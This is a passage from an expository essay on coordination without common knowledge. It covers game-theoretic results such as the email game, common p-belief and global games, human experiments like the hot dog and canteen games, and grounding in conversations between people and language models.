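The formula also assumes that the event is built from facts that one party or another can observe. "The check passed" qualifies because the agent knows whether it did, but "the copy is sound" does not if the check can be wrong. For events that don't qualify, Kajii and Morris give a weaker bound of 1 − 2δ/(1 − 2p) for two parties with the same threshold. With M = 2, it guarantees only 90% when δ is 0.01, and nothing when δ is 0.1.

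A common prior is also essential. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two parties have different priors over a long row of states. One party's prior puts nearly all its weight on the odd-numbered states, and the other's puts nearly all its weight on the even-numbered ones. With 200 states and 99% of the weight on the favoured states, both parties are 99% sure of the event beforehand, yet it is never common p-belief for any p above 0.01. An operator and an AI system could therefore agree that an action is almost certainly right and still have no guarantee of this kind.

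Larger groups need lower thresholds, because the thresholds of all the parties must add up to less than 1. If ten parties have the same threshold, it must be below 10%. This limit is less restrictive if the action can succeed without everyone. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* gives an example in which citizens on a large grid each see four neighbours. The public mood is equally likely to be hostile or friendly to the government. If it is hostile, 80% of citizens are willing to revolt, and if it is friendly, 20% are. A willing citizen joins the revolt if she thinks there is at least a 2/5 chance that half the population will join.

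Suppose a willing citizen sees two willing neighbours and two unwilling ones. By Bayes' rule, she gives the hostile state a probability of 80%. In that state, about 78% of citizens are willing and have at least two willing neighbours. If all of them plan to revolt, well over half the population will join in, so each is right to revolt. This works even though many citizens see too little support and stay at home.

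### Uncertain delay

In another of Morris and Shin's examples, messages always arrive, but the generals don't know exactly when. A learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends B a single message, which is equally likely to arrive at once or after a short delay, say one second. They have no synchronised clocks. During each second, a general gains 1 if both are attacking and loses M if he is attacking alone.

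Generals who follow rules can coordinate without difficulty. A attacks as soon as he sends the message and B attacks as soon as it arrives, so A attacks alone for at most a second. If M = 2 and the attack lasts ten hours, A loses an average of 1 point from the delay and gains almost 36,000 from the attack.

Generals who act strategically never attack. Suppose A plans to attack x seconds after sending the message, and B plans to attack y seconds after receiving it.

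1. When y seconds have passed since A sent the message, there is an even chance that B is already attacking and an even chance that B will start a second later. Attacking during that second is worth 1/2 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2 to A, so he waits until it is over. This means that x must be y + 1.
2. B knows that A starts x seconds after sending the message, but not how long ago that was. Until x seconds after the message arrives, there is at best an even chance that A has started, so B also waits. This means that y must be equal to x.

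No finite times satisfy both conditions, so the only equilibrium is for neither general to attack. Shortening the delay does not help, because even if it were a thousandth of a second, each general would still want to start a thousandth of a second after the other.

The result depends on the generals counting the losses from every moment of a lone attack. If they share those losses, an even chance that the other is attacking is more than enough to justify attacking, and the plan to attack at once becomes an equilibrium. The plan is also an equilibrium if a lone attack of up to a second does no harm, as in the database case when the shop can tolerate thirty seconds of mismatch.

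### Choosing a point on a scale

The sufficiency theorem for common p-belief requires a finite number of actions. Morris and Shin use a peacetime story about the generals to show what can happen without this condition. The generals live in neighbouring towns and meet every weekend on the Main Street of General A's town. An open-air bar stands at one end (point 0) and an indoor restaurant at the other (point 1). The generals would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, but each can choose any point on the street.

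General A can see the weather. General B has only a forecast, which is wrong one time in a hundred. Dry and wet days are equally common. Whenever the forecast is right, the weather is therefore common 0.99-belief. If A chooses point x and B chooses point y, A's payoff is −(x − y)² − y on a dry day and −(x − y)² + y on a wet one. B's payoff is the same, but with x instead of y in the last term. Neither general's own choice affects the last term of his payoff, so each tries to choose a point as close as possible to the other's.

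With a squared distance, the best choice is the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by their probabilities. On a dry day, A gives probability 0.99 to B having a dry forecast and 0.01 to B having a wet one. This gives two equations for A:

- A's dry point = 0.99 × B's dry point + 0.01 × B's wet point
- A's wet point = 0.01 × B's dry point + 0.99 × B's wet point

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the distance between A's two points must be 0.98 times the distance between B's. By the same reasoning, the distance between B's points must be 0.98 times the distance between A's. Both can be true only if both distances are 0. So in every equilibrium, the generals go to the same spot whatever the weather, and a more accurate forecast doesn't change this unless it is perfect.

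They lose nearly all the benefit of having two meeting places. If both followed the obvious rule of using the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, A's average payoff would be 0.48 and B's would be 0.49. With a fixed meeting point, each gets 0 on average. But the rule is not an equilibrium, because A can raise his payoff by just 0.0001 on a dry day by standing at 0.01 instead of 0, in case B has the wrong forecast. If B adjusts in response, A has a reason to move a little further, and after 35 such adjustments the distance between a general's dry and wet points has halved.

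Shin and Williamson (1996) prove a general version of this result in *How Much Common Belief Is Necessary for a Convention?* According to Morris and Shin, the paper shows that if people choose from a continuum, a convention can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur, so common p-belief is not enough for any p below 1.

Morris and Shin suggest that this may help to explain why many conventions are so simple. Men don't switch from jackets to T-shirts at dinner when the temperature passes a certain point, and no language has a sentence whose meaning changes at the weekend. But this explanation assumes that people respond to extremely small gains. Suppose the generals can stop only at lamp posts, evenly spaced from the bar to the restaurant. If the lamp posts are more than 2% of the street apart, moving from the bar to the next one would add more to A's distance from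 B on most dry days than it would remove on the few days when B's forecast is wrong. The obvious rule is then an equilibrium. With lamp posts 0.1% apart, the generals' dry and wet points can differ by at most 5% of the street. Restricting the parties to a few clearly separate options therefore restores the convention, even though nobody learns anything new about the weather.

### Noisy observation without messages

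Problems like the generals' also arise without messages or forecasts, when people look at the same thing and see it slightly differently. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, call such a situation a global game. Nature draws the payoffs at random from some range, and each player observes them with a small error.

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates the idea with a game in which two parties each choose whether to attack. Let θ measure how favourable conditions are. Each party gets θ if both attack and θ − 1 if it attacks alone, and a party that does not attack gets 0. If θ is below 0, attacking is a mistake whatever the other party does, and if θ is above 1, attacking is always right. If θ is between 0 and 1 and its exact value is common knowledge, there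 are two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does.

Now suppose all values of θ over a wide range are equally likely beforehand, and each party gets its own reading of θ, with an error of at most 0.01. Each party's best estimate of θ is then its own reading, and the other party's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than that.

- No party attacks with a reading below 0. A party whose reading is exactly 0 therefore gives at least an even chance to the other staying, and attacking is worth at most 0 − 0.5. So it stays too, as does a party with a slightly higher reading.
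- Suppose this argument has already ruled out attacking below 0.3. At 0.3, the same reasoning shows that attacking is worth at most 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the cut-off rises further. It stops rising only when it reaches 0.5.
- The argument also works downwards from 1. Suppose it has shown that everyone attacks above 0.7. At 0.7, attacking is worth at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the cut-off falls until it too reaches 0.5.

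Both parties therefore attack when they observe a value of θ above 0.5 and stay when they observe one below it. There were two equilibria when θ was common knowledge, but this plan is the only one left when the parties observe θ with a small error.

Van Damme and Carlsson prove that this happens in all games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this means each player takes the action that is best for someone who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. With separate losses and M = 2, the generals stay in camp, because each needs a probability of 2/3 that the other will attack. If they share the losses, each needs only 0.4, so they attack. Sharing losses therefore helps more here than in the email game, where it made a joint attack possible but did not rule out staying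 in camp.

With more players or more actions, noise still leads to a single outcome, at least if each player has more reason to raise his action when others raise theirs. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves this and finds that the outcome may depend on the fine details of the noise, but it also gives conditions on the payoffs under which those details don't matter.

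Public information can also change the outcome. In an example that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, each party has its own reading of θ and also sees a public estimate. The public estimate is much less accurate than the parties' own readings, but each party can use it to predict what the other will do. A low enough public estimate pushes the cut-off towards 1, and a high enough one pushes it towards 0. Two parties who both read 0.6 could therefore attack or stay depending on the public estimate.

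Whether these models have a single equilibrium depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones, and market prices are public signals that can restore multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin also discuss this common criticism in slides on the *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007).

### How much the choice of perturbation decides

Small uncertainties can select one equilibrium, but which one may depend on the kind of uncertainty. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two versions of the email game. In both, the players automatically exchange messages when θ is 2/5, and messages get lost half the time. A player should then attack only if he thinks the other will attack with a probability of at least 3/5.

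In the first version, the value is either 2/5 or −2/5, and attacking is always wrong when it is −2/5. A player who has received no reply assigns probability 2/3 to his last message having been lost. If the other player stays in that case, attacking is worth at most 2/5 − 2/3 = −4/15. As in Rubinstein's game, nobody ever attacks.

In the second version, the alternative value of θ is 6/5, at which a player should attack even if the other stays. Player 1 then attacks without sending a message. If player 2 receives no message, he assigns probability 2/3 to θ being 6/5, so he attacks too. If θ is 2/5 and player 1 has sent a message but received no reply, he assigns probability 2/3 to the message having been lost, in which case player 2 attacks. Attacking is therefore worth at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15 to player 1, so he attacks. The same argument applies after every further message, so both players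 always attack.

After a thousand messages, the players in both versions know that θ is 2/5 and share this knowledge to about the thousandth order. Players in one version still do the opposite of players in the other, because the versions differ in what would have happened if no message had been sent.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is possible in a very wide range of games. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those that survive when players repeatedly rule out any action that is not best against some belief about the remaining actions. When it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, both attacking and staying are rationalizable. For any rationalizable action in a model with finitely many states, one can change the player's beliefs, keeping them almost the same up to any chosen order, so that this action becomes the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if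 the beliefs are changed again by a small enough amount.

This makes behaviour very hard to predict from the outside. A researcher might know two players' beliefs about each other up to the fiftieth order and predict that they will attack because this is best for both. Beliefs at the fifty-first order or higher could still make staying the only reasonable choice. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust to these unknown beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable plan. A theory for choosing between equilibria therefore adds no robust predictions.

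Kajii and Morris reach a less pessimistic conclusion because they define a small change differently. They count a change as small only if the original payoffs have a prior probability close to 1. The second email game is not a small change in this sense, because θ is 2/5 with a prior probability of only 1/2. They call an equilibrium robust if every sufficiently small change leaves an equilibrium with similar behaviour. Almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in definite actions, the robust one is the risk-dominant one.

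Even by this standard, some larger games have no robust equilibrium. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. A player who chooses Safe always gets 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 for differing from one particular opponent, −1 for matching him and 0 if he plays Safe. The only equilibrium is for all three to play Safe. Now suppose there is a tiny chance that one player prefers Heads. In a nearby state, another player thinks this is at least 2/3 likely and plays Tails against him. A third then has a reason to play Heads, and the same reasoning continues from state to state until nobody plays Safe in any of them. Kajii and Morris note that this requires a long chain of related doubts. If the number of possible states is limited, or the players' signals about payoffs are independent, every strict equilibrium is robust.

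Weinstein and Yildiz defend their standard for situations in which people already have beliefs about each other and there was no earlier stage with agreed probabilities. An operator meeting an unfamiliar AI system may be in this position. But their theorem assumes that, for every action, some possible payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the other players did. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this is often an unnecessarily demanding test, because it relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs. For instance, if everyone knows that a joint attack could never be a mistake, there is no reason to test a prediction against the possibility that the attack is a mistake.

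The theorem also doesn't show that the parties themselves will be unable to coordinate. It measures closeness by orders of belief, which the email game had already shown to be a poor guide to behaviour. The two versions of that game are far apart when measured by common p-belief. In the second version, θ is always positive, so it is common knowledge that a joint attack would be worthwhile. In the first version, this is never even common 1/2-belief.

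| Condition | Effect on coordination | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The parties reliably follow fixed rules | A reliable channel is enough | Morris and Shin |
| Strategic parties, and only the one that acts alone loses | They need common p-belief with p at least M/(M + 1) | Morris and Shin |
| Strategic parties who share the loss equally | The threshold falls to M/(2M + 1), which is below 1/2 | Morris and Shin |
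| Shared losses, a common prior and a small δ | An equilibrium exists with joint action at least 1 − δ(M + 1) of the time, through any channel | Kajii and Morris |
| Uncertain delay, with a separate loss for every moment alone | Strategic parties never start | Morris and Shin |
| A continuous range of actions | Conventions can depend only on common knowledge | Shin and Williamson |
| Two parties, two actions and very small private errors | Only the risk-dominant choice survives | van Damme and Carlsson |
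| An observer knows beliefs only up to a finite order | Any rationalizable action could be the only one left | Weinstein and Yildiz |

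## How people coordinate with less than common knowledge

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave like the players in his proof, and in experiments they often don't. Many people take a joint risk when they have far less than common knowledge, although more do so after a public announcement than after private messages. They also misjudge how much knowledge they share, which can cost them a lot of money.

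### Butchers and bakers

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014) describes a game in which one participant plays a baker and the other a butcher. They can work alone, selling dinner rolls and chicken wings for a guaranteed profit, or work together to sell hot dogs, which may earn them more. But a shopkeeper who prepares for hot dogs while the other works alone earns nothing. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in four experiments.

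Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, give the payoffs for one version. Working alone earns 1. Hot dogs earn each shopkeeper 1.1 on a good day and 0.4 on a bad one. On a good day, a shopkeeper risks losing 1 to gain 0.1. M is therefore 10, and hot dogs are worth trying only if the other shopkeeper is at least 10/11 (about 91%) likely to try them too.

Every participant learned that the day was good. They differed in what they learned about their partner, here described from the baker's side.

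| Condition | What the baker learns | Share who tried hot dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The messenger has not seen the butcher | About 10% |
| Secondary | The butcher knows the price, but not that the baker knows it | Just under half |
| Tertiary | The butcher knows the price and knows that the baker knows it, but not that the baker knows this | Just under half |
| Common | A loudspeaker announced the price to both | About 85% |

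The first three figures come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. The last comes from Thomas's summary in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), where he gave the results as about 15% for private knowledge, 50% for shared knowledge and 85% for common knowledge.

Common knowledge clearly makes a difference, but nearly half of the people with shared knowledge also took the risk. A rough estimate from Thomas's figures (not part of the study) suggests that this was a bad bet. In the secondary condition, the butcher has only private knowledge. If he behaves like others with private knowledge, he tries hot dogs about 15% of the time, so the baker's attempt earns an average of 0.15 × 1.1, or about 0.17, when she could have had 1 for certain. In the tertiary condition, an attempt earns about 0.55. Even after the loudspeaker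 announcement, it earns only about 0.94, because the butcher tries hot dogs 85% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold.

The participants also took little notice of the payoffs. In the theory, the required confidence depends on M, but Thomas found much the same pattern when he varied the payoffs. People seem to have responded to the kind of knowledge they had without working out how confident they needed to be to take the risk.

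De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) report in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* that people also distinguish common knowledge from other kinds of knowledge when they interpret innuendo or decide whether to help someone in trouble.

### Testing common p-belief against other explanations

Krafft and colleagues used the hot dog data to compare four rules that a shopkeeper might follow.

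- **Rational p-belief.** Make hot dogs only if you give a probability of at least 91% to there being common 0.91-belief that the price is good.
- **Matched p-belief.** Find the highest p for which you p-believe that there is common p-belief in a good price, then make hot dogs with that probability. If p is 0.5, you try half the time.
- **Level-k reasoning.** Choose the best reply to a partner one level below you, where level 0 looks only at the price.
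- **Iterated matching.** Reason through the same levels, but choose hot dogs with a certain probability at each level instead of making a definite choice.

The second rule is based on probability matching, a habit psychologists have observed in many experiments. People who do this choose an option about as often as they expect it to be the best one, so the rule doesn't maximise anyone's payoff.

To calculate the beliefs, Krafft and colleagues modeled what participants would assume about the messenger. In their model, he visits each shopkeeper with probability 1/2, and when he visits the first, he also reveals his plans for the second with probability 1/2. The price is good 25% of the time. In the secondary condition, the butcher therefore thinks there is a 1/2 probability that the messenger visited the baker too. In the tertiary condition, he thinks there is a 1/2 probability that the baker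 heard about the messenger's plan to visit the butcher. The highest p for which there is common p-belief is 0.5 in both conditions, because it depends on the weakest belief at any level.

The next table shows the predictions that follow from their descriptions of the four rules, using the number of reasoning steps that fitted best.

| Rule | Private | Secondary | Tertiary | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
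| Rational p-belief | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Matched p-belief | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Level-k, one step | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated matching, three steps | 2% | 53% | 81% | 100% |
| People, approximately | 10–15% | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Matched p-belief fitted best, with iterated matching second. The main advantage of matched p-belief is that it predicts the same result in the two middle conditions. The extra level of knowledge in the tertiary condition made no visible difference to what people did, and Krafft and colleagues could not find a version of step-by-step reasoning that reproduced this without fitting badly elsewhere.

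The evidence for matched p-belief is weaker than the table suggests. It consists of four averages, and the modellers had no separate data on which to test the rule. They also chose a 25% prior over a 50% one, and one reading of the private condition over another, because these choices fitted better. With either alternative, the rule would predict 50% for private knowledge too, which is far too high. An average of 50% could mean that each person chose at random with even odds, or that half of the participants were sure the messages were enough and the other half were sure they were not. Krafft and colleagues accept that their rule may be approximating a population in which people interpret the situation differently.

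Still, the results are hard to reconcile with players who calculate common p-belief correctly and maximise their payoffs, because such players would not have tried to make hot dogs after hearing from the messenger.

### The canteen game

The messenger told the shopkeepers exactly who knew what. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025) studied what happens when people have to work this out for themselves.

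In one coordination game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. They most prefer to have coffee together in the canteen, which is possible only if both arrive before 9:00. Their second choice is for both to go to their offices. After choosing, each player rates how certain they are that the other made the same choice.

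A person who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether her colleague will arrive in time. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time, and if she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that her colleague knows this. Each ten minutes earlier adds another order of mutual knowledge, but never produces common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues prove that going to the office every time is the only plan that never separates the pair. If one player goes to the canteen when arriving at 8:20, the other must do so when arriving at 8:30 to be sure of meeting, so the first must also do so when arriving at 8:40, and so on until somebody who arrives at 9:00 has to go there.

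Online players started with $10 and lost some of it in every round. If they were completely certain of their choices, meeting in the canteen cost each of them $0.01, both going to the office cost $0.02, and choosing differently cost $9.21. Players who said they were less certain lost less when they were wrong. The game ended when either player ran out of money. Two groups of students played a longer version with an imaginary $30.

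| Group | People | Maximum rounds | Average rounds played | Lost everything | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 680 | 10 | 6.3 | 53% | $1.59 |
| Students of AI and multi-agent systems | 80 | 30 | 27 | 18% | $0.83 |
| Students of introductory AI | 42 | 30 | 24.1 | 31% | $0.98 |

A pair of online players would have kept $9.80 each by always choosing the office with full certainty. On average, players kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs had any money left after ten rounds.

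Players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, compared with about half the time at 8:50 and rarely at 9:00. When both arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, they chose differently almost half the time.

Players didn't learn to avoid these failures. After choosing differently from a colleague, they became somewhat less certain, and the online players chose the canteen a little less often. But their later failures happened at earlier arrival times. The proportion choosing the canteen at 8:40 and 8:50 stayed about the same from the first round to the last.

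### Reasonable choices and mistaken beliefs

A player who goes to the office at 8:50 can still incur the penalty for choosing differently, because it applies to both players. Bolander and colleagues nevertheless argue that the office is the best choice at that time because the penalty is so high.

Suppose you arrive at 8:50 and everyone who arrives earlier goes to the canteen. Your colleague is equally likely to arrive at 8:40 and go to the canteen, or at 9:00 and go to the office. Either choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the canteen is very slightly better because success there costs one cent less. This is the earlier case in which the generals share the losses, with M equal to 919 and a threshold just below 1/2.

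Going to the canteen whenever you arrive before 9:00 is therefore also an equilibrium if all pairs of arrival times are equally likely. It is much worse than always going to the office, because the two players end up in different places in one round out of six, which costs fully certain players an average of $1.54 per round. The online players did about as badly.

For a player who arrived at 8:40, the canteen was clearly the right choice, given what other players were doing. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 would almost certainly go to the canteen, and one who arrived at 8:50 would go there about half the time, so the overall chance of meeting there was at least 70%. If only one player understood the proof and always chose the office, that player would have missed an early-arriving colleague about nine times out of ten. Always choosing the office was safe only if both players did it, and they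 could not agree on a plan beforehand.

The players' answers to questions after the game show that they made a mistake, although their choices during it do not. Bolander et al. asked them to imagine agreeing with a colleague on a time when it would be safe to go to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. This question removes one of the more charitable explanations, that a player in the game might understand the proof but doubt that the colleague does, much as Lederman's generals doubt each other's rationality. That doubt should not matter if the two can agree on a plan first.

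In reply to another question, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both were in time. Some may have used the phrase in its everyday sense, but the certainty ratings also suggest overconfidence. If players had understood that a colleague arriving at 8:50 was about equally likely to make either choice, they should have been much less certain at that time than they were.

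Bolander and colleagues also checked whether the story had misled people, perhaps because some players like coffee. They gave 12 students cards numbered from 2 to 10, with the two players' numbers always one apart, and replaced the canteen and the office with white and black stones. They read the rules aloud to the whole class, and both players lost everything they had won if their choices didn't match. The students still chose white more than 90% of the time with a 6, equivalent to arriving at 8:30. With an 8, equivalent to 8:50, they chose it only about 20% of the time, so the harsher penalty may have made them more careful near the limit. In interviews afterwards, most believed that white was completely safe with a low enough number. Only one student had doubted this from the start.

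### How people recognise common knowledge

If people mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge, it may be because they don't build up common knowledge one level at a time. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people combine a limited ability to follow nested beliefs with an intuitive sense that some events are public. They point out that the earlier experiments could not establish this, since a public signal might trigger coordination directly, without anyone thinking about beliefs, just as the full moon triggers corals to release their eggs and sperm together.

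In one study, 69 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. Nine were excluded because they failed a comprehension check. In one version, a car crashes in front of the garden where Edward and Sally are talking. In other versions, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate. Participants then rated, from 1 to 100, how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs.

When the two characters saw the crash together, the average rating for Edward's belief that it had happened was 88. The ratings for beliefs with two, four and six levels of "Sally knows that I know" were 76, 74 and 73. They hardly fell after the second level, even though the sentences became very hard to follow. People judging a public event apparently don't need to check each level separately.

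The researchers also wrote a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could be expected to understand, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. For the public event, 63% thought so. When Sally had learned about the crash without Edward's knowledge, 23% thought so, although even the lower levels aren't justified in that case. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons in which two guards saw someone spill coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 90% accepted the 18-level belief, compared with 18% when neither could see the other.

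These participants were judging characters in a story and had no money at stake. Their errors were also much less common than the canteen players' false belief in a safe time. This may be because the stories made it obvious whether an event was public, whereas an early arrival can feel as safe as a public announcement. The mistake is easy to make even with time to think. Two of the researchers made a similar one while designing the cartoons, crediting the characters with one more level of knowledge than they had. The third researcher noticed it.

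### Limited reasoning and useful habits

The full argument against going to the canteen takes five steps, working back from 9:00 to 8:10, and separate evidence suggests that few people could follow it that far. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015), the economist Terri Kneeland arranged players in a ring, so that each player's payoff depended on the next player's choice. One player had an action that was best whatever anyone else did. Kneeland changed that player's payoffs and observed how many steps back along the ring the others adjusted their choices. She classified 93% of her participants as rational, 71% as also believing that others were rational, 44% as also believing that others believed this, and 22% as reasoning one level further.

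Limited reasoning explains why so few canteen players saw that there was no safe time, but it explains less well what people did. If people in the hot dog game were counting levels of knowledge, an extra level should have changed some of their choices, yet the secondary and tertiary conditions produced almost the same result. In the canteen game, more reasoning wouldn't have led a payoff-maximising player to switch to the office unless she expected her colleague to switch too.

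The willingness to take joint risks could also be a useful habit. In *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021) built a mathematical model in which a bias towards optimism and the ability to plan ahead both make coordination more common. They suggest that people may be good at coordinating because of such biases. Their result is theoretical, but it fits the canteen players who arrived early and usually met for coffee. Bolander and colleagues add that failing to coordinate usually has milder consequences in real life than it did in their game.

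The hot dog experiments are harder to explain this way. If the estimate above is roughly right, people with shared knowledge gave up most of a guaranteed profit for a small chance of a slightly larger one. A habit of trying to cooperate may work well when the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small, but these participants tried to cooperate about as often when the payoffs changed.

Common knowledge may matter less when people can learn from each other's choices. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had groups choose repeatedly between a safe payoff and an attack that succeeded only if enough players joined. In some sessions all players saw the exact number describing the conditions, and in others each player saw a slightly different one. Theory predicts a single equilibrium only when the numbers are private, as in other global games.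 But players in both kinds of session mostly attacked when their number was past some cut-off. Sharing the number made them only somewhat more willing to attack, a far smaller difference than the one between the messenger and the loudspeaker.

### Predicting a human partner

Coordinating with people requires predicting what they will do, including their mistakes. Krafft and colleagues tested this in a simulation that paired computer agents with the human choices from the hot dog experiments. One agent cooperated whenever it knew that the price was good. A second cooperated whenever it knew that both sides knew this. A third assumed that people follow the matched p-belief rule and chose the action that would earn it the most if they did.

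The first agent did well when the risk was low and the second when it was high. The third did well in both cases, and did worse than always working alone only when the risk was very high. But the simulation used the same human data that had led the researchers to prefer the matched p-belief rule, and assumed that people would behave the same way over a wide range of payoffs. It also left out how people might behave differently if they knew their partner was a computer.

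## Whether language models build mutual understanding

In Rubinstein's email game, a message between the generals either arrives or gets lost, and a general who receives it knows exactly what it means. A real message can also arrive intact and be misunderstood, which is harder to detect. A general whose email is lost gets no reply, so he has reason to suspect a problem. If the other general misreads the email, he may get a prompt reply that shows no sign of the misunderstanding.

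Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe four possible states of a listener. She may not have noticed that anyone spoke, noticed but not heard the words, heard the words correctly but not understood what the speaker meant, or understood it. They illustrate the difference between the last two with a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where. Chico has heard the words but not understood that Groucho is introducing him. An automatic receipt from a computer shows at most that the computer received the words.

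### Common ground and the grounding criterion

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation assume is understood between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* traces the term to lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967. In his chapter *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark treats two people's common ground as roughly the sum of their mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. He warns that the best-known representation of it is psychologically impossible.

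Clark's alternative needs no endless chain of beliefs. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two people sitting together as a dark cloud approaches. The situation indicates to both of them that rain is coming and that they are both in that situation, so it works much like a public event in Aumann's model. But indicating something is weaker than proving it, because what people infer depends on their background assumptions, and they may infer only the first few levels of the chain.

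Grounding is the process of adding to this common ground. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until he clears up her doubt about what he said. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it.

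The evidence of understanding does not have to be conclusive. Under the grounding criterion, speaker and listener try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer had already stated the criterion in nearly the same words in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989).

Clark and Brennan argue that people want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. A listener can provide it by saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention or by taking a relevant next turn, such as answering the question. An "uh huh" is also a message, and the listener might want evidence that it got through, which seems to lead back to the endless emails. A relevant next turn avoids this because it accepts the previous contribution and starts the next one at the same time. In one of their examples, a caller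 reads out part of a book number, the other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other person says "thanks very much", which nobody needs to confirm.

Like common p-belief, the grounding criterion requires more when more is at stake. In Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don will need strong evidence that Michael has understood him if Don really hates being stood up in public places. A game theorist would give Don a large M and a threshold of M/(M + 1). Clark's criterion doesn't set a numerical threshold or specify how confident each party must be of the other's confidence. That is reasonable for describing ordinary talk, but deciding when an AI agent may act requires something more definite.

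An invented example combines the two ideas. Suppose M = 9 in the database case, so the agent should switch only if it is at least 90% confident that the operator will divert the traffic. Suppose also that most operators take "ready" as their cue to divert it, but 15% think it means that the copy is waiting for their inspection. Automatic receipts between the computers can't raise the agent's confidence above 85%, however many arrive. An "OK" from the operator doesn't help either if both kinds of operator would send it.

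Suppose the agent instead asks the operator to describe what they will do next. Operators who understood always answer correctly, and one in five of the others does so by chance. A correct answer then raises the agent's confidence that the operator understood from 85% to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2), or about 97%. A reply is useful only to the extent that someone who had misunderstood would have replied differently. This is a demanding test for a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, because it can plausibly restate an instruction that it then fails to follow.

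### Measuring grounding in conversations with models

Researchers can look for grounding by labelling what each side does in a conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses seven labels, including acknowledging, following up, clarifying, repairing and reformulating. The study also provides a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, divided almost equally between four categories called advancing, addressing, disambiguating and no grounding. It makes sense to include the last category, because questioning every request would frustrate users as much as never asking.

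The labelling is a source of error. The researchers had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, label 30 test conversations containing 108 acts. Its average F1 score was 0.75, where 1 would mean it found every act of each kind and never applied a label wrongly. For clarifications, of which the test contained only seven, the score was 0.67, or about one mistake for every clarification it labelled correctly. Large differences between people and models could still be real despite errors of this size, but small ones are less certain.

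Counting acts such as acknowledgements also can't show whether the speaker has understood. An acknowledgement from a colleague is good evidence of understanding because people who haven't followed usually look puzzled or ask a question. A model may produce the same words without the same connection to what happens next, like the "OK" that proves nothing in de Jaegher's game.

Text also lacks continued attention, which Clark and Brennan consider the most basic form of evidence of understanding. A person who types an instruction to a model and then says nothing might be satisfied or might have left the room. Ye and colleagues simulated a population in which replies can go missing and senders must interpret the silence. The agents represent people who repeatedly pass on one of several competing pieces of information and adjust their beliefs about what others know. When senders often missed the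 reply and took silence as rejection, the whole population settled on a single common ground. When senders took silence as acceptance and had many pieces of information to choose from, most agents ended up with unrelated ideas of what everyone shared. The simulation shows that the rule for interpreting silence can matter as much as the reliability of the channel, but it models gossip and slang, so the result may not carry over to a conversation between one person and one model.

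### Choosing alike without any messages

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In one game, two people each name a number between 1 and 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such conspicuous answers focal points.

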